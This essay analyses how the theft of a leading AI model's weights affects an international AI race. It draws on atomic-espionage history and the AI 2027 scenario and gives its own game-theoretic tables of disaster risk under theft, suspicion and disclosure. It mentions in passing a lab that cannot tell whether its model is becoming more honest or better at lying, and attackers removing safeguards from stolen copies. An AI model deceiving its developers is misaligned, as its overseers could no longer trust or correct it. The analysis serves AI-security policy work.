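Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received, but he accepts that they reduced uncertainty. Even reducing uncertainty may have mattered. Stalin had refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South for fear of American intervention, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep the Americans out.

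Exposing the spies had effects too. In 1946, the news that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for Moscow may have reduced the chance that governments would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

The essay's author accepted that a narrower gap can also make a race safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, for example, a hostile follower stops gambling once it catches up. But the author thought that greater enmity would outweigh this effect. Countermeasures can also do harm. Secrecy hides safety problems from people who could fix them, and security vetting can drive out good scientists. The United States deported the engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

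One reader replied that states routinely spy on each other and expect it, so exposing a spy provokes little more than ritual outrage. The author answered that an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive post is different. The theft of a leading AI model would probably also be an exception. After the distillation disclosures of February 2026, Just Security, a law and policy site, published a call for government action on the grounds that the extracted capabilities could reach China's military and intelligence services. The theft of a whole model would strengthen such calls.

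The reader also pointed out that a leader can justify extra precautions only if it knows it is ahead. Under perfect secrecy, a prudent developer would assume that its rival was at least level and cut its precautions accordingly. The author replied that a rival's achievements can be public while its techniques stay secret. This is roughly the case in 2026, when laboratories release their models but hide much of how they made them. A theft makes this knowledge unreliable because the leader still judges its rival by the rival's released models.

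### The theft in *AI 2027*

The same reader complained that race models leave out what a frightened government might do besides speed up its research, such as sabotage or war. Both are threats in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. In February 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has an unreleased model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. Chinese agents copy it in under two hours by taking about 4% of the weights from each of some 25 servers.

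A monitoring system detects the odd transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, but they do no serious damage because China has moved much of its computing power into a heavily protected zone. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

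The scenario is fiction, but it shows how a confidential report could lead to a confrontation before any public announcement. It is less helpful for judging how the theft affects safety. Two months after the theft, OpenBrain can't tell whether its next model has become more honest or better at lying, and it carries on because its methods seem to work well enough. The company might have done the same without the theft. A formal model can hold everything else fixed and change only the theft and who knows about it.

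### One theft, four states of knowledge

Suppose two rivals have an enmity of 0.8, one leads by 0.6, and both believe this. The follower then steals the leader's model. Assume for now that the theft makes them exactly equal. The figures that follow come from an original, unpublished calculation that applies the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues to a case they left for later work.

Let v and t be the safety levels of the victim and the thief, and V and T their chances of winning. The reasoning is the same as for a known tie, except that the two sides can now differ. Trimming the victim's safety by ε raises its chance of winning by mVTε, each extra win is worth v − (1 − e)t, and the added risk costs Vε. The gain equals the loss when

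v − (1 − e)t = 1/(mT)

The thief's equation is the same with the roles swapped:

t − (1 − e)v = 1/(mV)

Both safety levels have a cap of 1. In a known tie, the equations reduce to s = 2/(me).

At m = 5 with no theft, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.84 and the follower chooses 0.44. The leader wins 73% of the time. Weighting each side's risk by its chance of winning gives a 27% chance of disaster.

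If the victim doesn't notice the theft, it keeps v at 0.84. The thief knows that the two are level and that its rival is unaware. Putting this value of v into the thief's equation gives t = 0.72, so stealing the model makes the thief more careful, because danger hurts it only when it wins, and it now wins 64% of the time. The risk falls slightly, to 24%.

Next, suppose the victim discovers the theft and the thief doesn't realise. The thief keeps its safety at 0.72, while the victim cuts its own to 0.64 and wins 60% of the time. The risk is 32%. Once the thief learns that the victim knows, it can no longer count on a complacent rival and cuts its safety too, which leads the victim to cut further. Both settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the risk rises to 50%.

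| Decisiveness (m) | No theft | Theft, victim unaware | Victim knows, thief doesn't realise | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 27% | 24% | 32% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Infinite | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The victim's chance of winning changes much more than the risk does:

| Decisiveness (m) | No theft | Theft, victim unaware | Victim knows, thief doesn't realise | Both know |
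|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 36% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 84% | 23% | 72% | 50% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the leader's rule of Δ/e gives it a safety level of 0.75. A thief that the victim hasn't noticed can win for certain by choosing a slightly lower level, so the risk stays at about 25%. A victim that secretly knows about the theft can undercut the thief in the same way. Both drop every precaution only when each knows that the other knows.

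In this model, the theft alone hardly changes the risk at m = 5. The risk rises when the victim learns of the theft, and again when the thief learns that the victim knows. A confidential report therefore doesn't prevent the first rise, and it delays the second only until the thief finds out. At m = 2 the risk doesn't rise, because luck matters so much that both sides take full precautions in a tie.

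Losing a larger lead raises the risk by more. With a lead of 1 instead of 0.6, the risk at m = 5 is 6% before the theft, 11% while the victim is unaware and 50% once both know.

If the revelation also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, the risk in a known tie rises from 50% to 60% at m = 5, and from 75% to 80% at m = 10. If only the victim becomes more hostile, the risk at m = 5 rises to 56%, because the thief responds to a less careful rival by taking fewer precautions too. At m = 2 the risk stays at zero even with maximum enmity.

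### Suspicion before proof

A company may suspect a theft long before it can prove one. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report in which the firm Gladstone AI says Chinese intelligence probably already has access to American laboratories' model weights. A leader that thinks there is even a small chance this is true has a reason to cut its precautions.

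At m = 5 and a safety level of 0.84, a leader whose lead is intact gains as much as it loses from a small cut in safety, about 0.73 per unit. If a theft has erased the lead, the same cut gains the leader 0.80 per unit and loses it only 0.36. The leader has to choose one safety level for both cases, so any chance of theft makes a small cut worthwhile.

The next table extends the calculation to a leader that is unsure whether a theft happened. Both sides know how likely the leader thinks that is, but only the rival knows whether it did.

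| Leader's estimate of the chance of theft | Leader's safety | Risk if there was a theft | Risk if there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 24% | 27% |
| 25% | 0.79 | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 33% | 35% |
| 75% | 0.61 | 41% | 43% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 52% |

A false suspicion is as dangerous as a well-founded one. A leader that became certain of a theft that never happened would almost double the risk, from 27% to 52%, even though its lead was intact. The risk rises gradually with suspicion, and a leader that puts the chance of theft at 25% adds only three or four percentage points. At m = 2, suspicion makes no difference, because the leader would take full precautions even if it were sure of a theft.

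Governments can therefore reduce the risk by helping companies find out quickly whether a theft took place, provided that most suspected thefts turn out not to have happened. When a theft did take place, a faster investigation makes the risk rise sooner in this model.

### Silence, a confidential report or an announcement

Which column of the first table applies depends on who sets the pace of research. If the company does, the race moves from the second column to the third when the company discovers the theft, whether or not it tells anyone. If the government does, by deciding how much testing to require or how hard to push, the race stays in the second column while the company keeps silent and moves to the third if the company confidentially reports the theft.

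Each side's expected score, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1, shows what it would want the other to know. These are the scores at m = 5:

| State of knowledge | Victim's score | Thief's score |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Theft, victim unaware | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Victim knows, thief doesn't realise | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both know | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a victim that has discovered the theft announces it, the victim's score falls from 0.44 to 0.30, the thief also does worse, and outsiders face more risk. In a single-choice race, then, there are reasons to keep quiet besides the company's embarrassment.

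Research on spying games has similar findings. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) summarises work by Solan and Yariv, who found that espionage affects a contest directly, through what the spy learns, and indirectly, through the target's awareness of the spy. It also describes a model by Barrachina and colleagues, in which a firm spies on an established company before deciding whether to enter its market. The established company benefits from the spying if everyone knows how accurate it is, but if only the spying firm knows, more accurate spying helps that firm.

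An announcement could still help by discouraging the next thief. In the table, stealing the model raises the thief's score by 0.28 if the victim never notices, but by only 0.06 if both sides end up knowing. A rule that forced companies to disclose every theft they discovered would remove most of the reward, at least where companies are good at discovering thefts.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses a related problem, in which a state can secretly build up its arms and its rival sees only an imperfect signal. A build-up that costs k and would be worth W if it stayed hidden isn't worthwhile when (1 − p)W ≤ k, where p is the probability that the signal reveals it. The rival in this model can respond with a preventive war, which is far harsher than responding to a theft with a press release.

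An announcement also reaches other developers. Suppose two American laboratories know they are level with each other and think nobody else is close. At e = 0.8 and m = 5, their risk is 50%. If they then learn that a thief has drawn level with them, the same method gives each a safety of 0.375 and a risk of 63%, because a small cut in precautions now overtakes two rivals. For n level developers, the rule is

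s = n/(me(n − 1))

The same thing happens in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where racing laboratories accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by enough. Adding a fourth equal competitor raises the required reduction from 0.083 to about 0.12, if nothing else changes.

In the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is about a month ahead of two other American companies, and DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals Agent-2. If the copy lets DeepCent keep up with OpenBrain, the other two American companies have a new rival ahead of them. They would have less reason to change course if only OpenBrain and the White House knew about the theft.

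| Response | Two rivals, m = 5 | Effects outside the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, while the government sets the pace | 24% | Nobody else looks for the same intruder, and the thief may come back |
| Confidential report | 32% until the thief realises, then 50% | The government can improve security, but it can also retaliate |
| Announcement | 50%, or 60% if enmity rises to 1 | Other developers can check their systems, but may also start to hurry; future thieves expect exposure |

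The percentages cover only a disaster caused by the winner of the race. They leave out the harm that someone could do with a stolen copy after removing its safeguards, and that harm is a strong reason to warn the people who would have to defend against it. A government could warn them in confidence, but telling more people makes a leak more likely. The figures for silence also apply only if the theft stays secret. It may come out later, along with the fact that the company hid it.

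### When rivals can respond

Stafford and colleagues' race suggests the opposite conclusion about a theft known to both sides. In the worked example with an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 41% when a hostile follower is one level behind and 6.8% when both have the better technology. A successful theft would lower the risk in that example, even after an announcement, provided the thief also gained the leader's understanding of how to use the technology safely.

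Catching up can also make an agreement possible. In the earlier example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader waits for its follower only if its lead is below about 0.29. Suppose the lead is 0.5, so both firms race and disaster is certain to happen eventually. Racing is then worth 0.57 to the leader and 0.13 to the follower, where 1 is what a firm would earn if both were at the leader's level.

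A theft that makes the two sides level cuts the victim's value sharply, to 0.345 if both keep racing or 0.400 if both pace. Mutual pacing is now the better option for the victim, and it would reduce the risk of disaster to zero. The thief's value triples to 0.400 if both pace. The victim would never have agreed to this while it led, and it may be unwilling to agree after the theft.

Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways to sustain a pacing deal, and a theft affects them differently. In one, firms look only at their current positions, so two level firms pace no matter how they became level. In the other, both pace until someone departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. If the firms count a theft as a departure, discovering it ends the deal. At these values, either arrangement is an equilibrium. If the hazard is above its upper cutoff, which is 1 here, firms can't credibly threaten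 to race forever.

Much therefore depends on whether the victim responds to the thief's new capabilities or to the theft itself. Governments rarely ignore the theft. After the Nunn May case, mistrust probably affected the nuclear negotiations more than any change in Soviet capability did, since the Soviet Union was still years from a bomb.

A theft could also damage trust between rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm is too sure that its rival is reckless. A theft is weak evidence of recklessness, though a government might take it as proof, because in the calculation above even an ordinary calculating rival gains from stealing the model in every state of knowledge. How carefully the thief tests the copy would be better evidence.

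The expectation of theft may also slow a leader down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, make a large capability advantage harder to achieve, which weakens the case for rushing to get one. The paper allows for two exceptions. Developers might learn to prevent such attacks reliably, perhaps with AI's help, or AI might improve itself so quickly that a leader gains a decisive advantage before anyone can steal from it. A leader that expected the second would have a reason to hurry because of the threat of theft.

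### Does a stolen copy make the thief equal?

The calculation so far assumes that the theft brings the thief exactly level with its rival, but a stolen model raises the thief's capability only to the extent that it helps with research.

In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, could have raised China's research speed by nearly 50%. Even so, DeepCent has to scramble to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and Russia gains little from its stolen algorithmic secrets because it has no comparable AI project. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* similarly argues that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

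The atomic spies showed that stolen knowledge can sometimes help a country get around a shortage. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, which made a simple uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen plutonium design needed less of that ore. Similarly, a country short of chips could steal a model and skip the enormous training run that produced it.

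Some of what makes a laboratory fast is hard to steal. Experienced researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, and they can't easily write it down. Algorithmic methods are easier to pass on. RAND counts them among the most valuable assets in AI, and a thief that takes them along with the weights is much better placed to build the next model. Spies may also have stolen the methods earlier without anyone noticing.

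A stolen model also loses value over time. RAND reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the training that a thief avoided by stealing a model would take half as much computing power eight months later, and a quarter as much after sixteen. The loss is faster in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and has Agent-3 within a month. A thief that got the full benefit of Agent-2 would then make three months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month, while OpenBrain made four.

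Suppose the lead of 0.6 in the calculation represents seven months, the average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. If the thief can use the copy but not build on it, the victim regains half its lead in three and a half months. After seven months, the thief's own programme has produced a model as good as the copy, and the theft no longer gives it an advantage. If the thief can build successors as quickly as the victim, the two stay level.

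A theft doesn't have to make the rivals equal to be dangerous, however. At e = 0.8 and m = 5, when both sides know the true gap, the risk depends on how much of the lead the theft removes:

| Share of the lead removed | Gap left | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 27% |
| A quarter | 0.45 | 36% |
| Half | 0.30 | 44% |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 48% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

Removing half the lead causes about three quarters of the increase in risk. If the thief can only use the copy, the risk would therefore fall slowly at first, from 50% to 44% over the first three and a half months, and then faster, to 27%. Each figure comes from a model in which developers choose only once, whereas real developers would keep revising their plans.

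The victim's beliefs about the copy may matter more than the thief's ability to use it. A thief that can't get the model working is as far behind as before, but if the victim assumes they are now level, the risk is 52%, as in the last row of the suspicion table. After an announcement, a credible estimate of the thief's computing power or tests of the thief's next released model could reassure the victim.

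### Games of one-sided knowledge

None of the published models covered here or found in a wider search solves a race in which rivals choose how much safety to give up and only one of them knows of a theft. The calculation above fills part of this gap by letting each side respond once to what it thinks the other believes. It doesn't let the victim learn from the thief's behaviour or the thief slow down to avoid giving itself away.

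Several models come close to the case of a revealed theft. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) models military contests in which an informed player can benefit by revealing its strength to an uncertain opponent. A thief with a working copy might reveal its strength to deter its victim. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose whether to pause or race. They leave out how unsure each state is about the gap between them, and suggest adding this in future work. They conjecture that whether a pause makes sense would also depend on whether the states disagree about the harm a misaligned superintelligence would do, and whether they know each other's beliefs.

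The closest match is *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024), which models a leader that has made one of the two breakthroughs needed to win and a chaser that has made none. The leader tends to put off work because it gives too much weight to immediate effort, and it learns of the chaser's first breakthrough only if the organiser announces it. With announcements, the leader starts work early if it hears that the chaser has caught up, and late if it hears nothing. Without them, it starts at a time in between, because it increasingly suspects that the chaser has caught up as the deadline approaches. Similarly, the unsure leader in the calculation above chooses a safety level between those it would choose if it knew the truth.

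Chen and Liu also find that the chaser never gives up sooner when its progress is hidden than when it is visible, because a leader that doesn't know it has lost its advantage is easier to beat. Hiding a breakthrough therefore helps the chaser much as hiding a theft helps the thief. But the contestants in their model choose only when to work, and neither can cause a disaster by working too fast.
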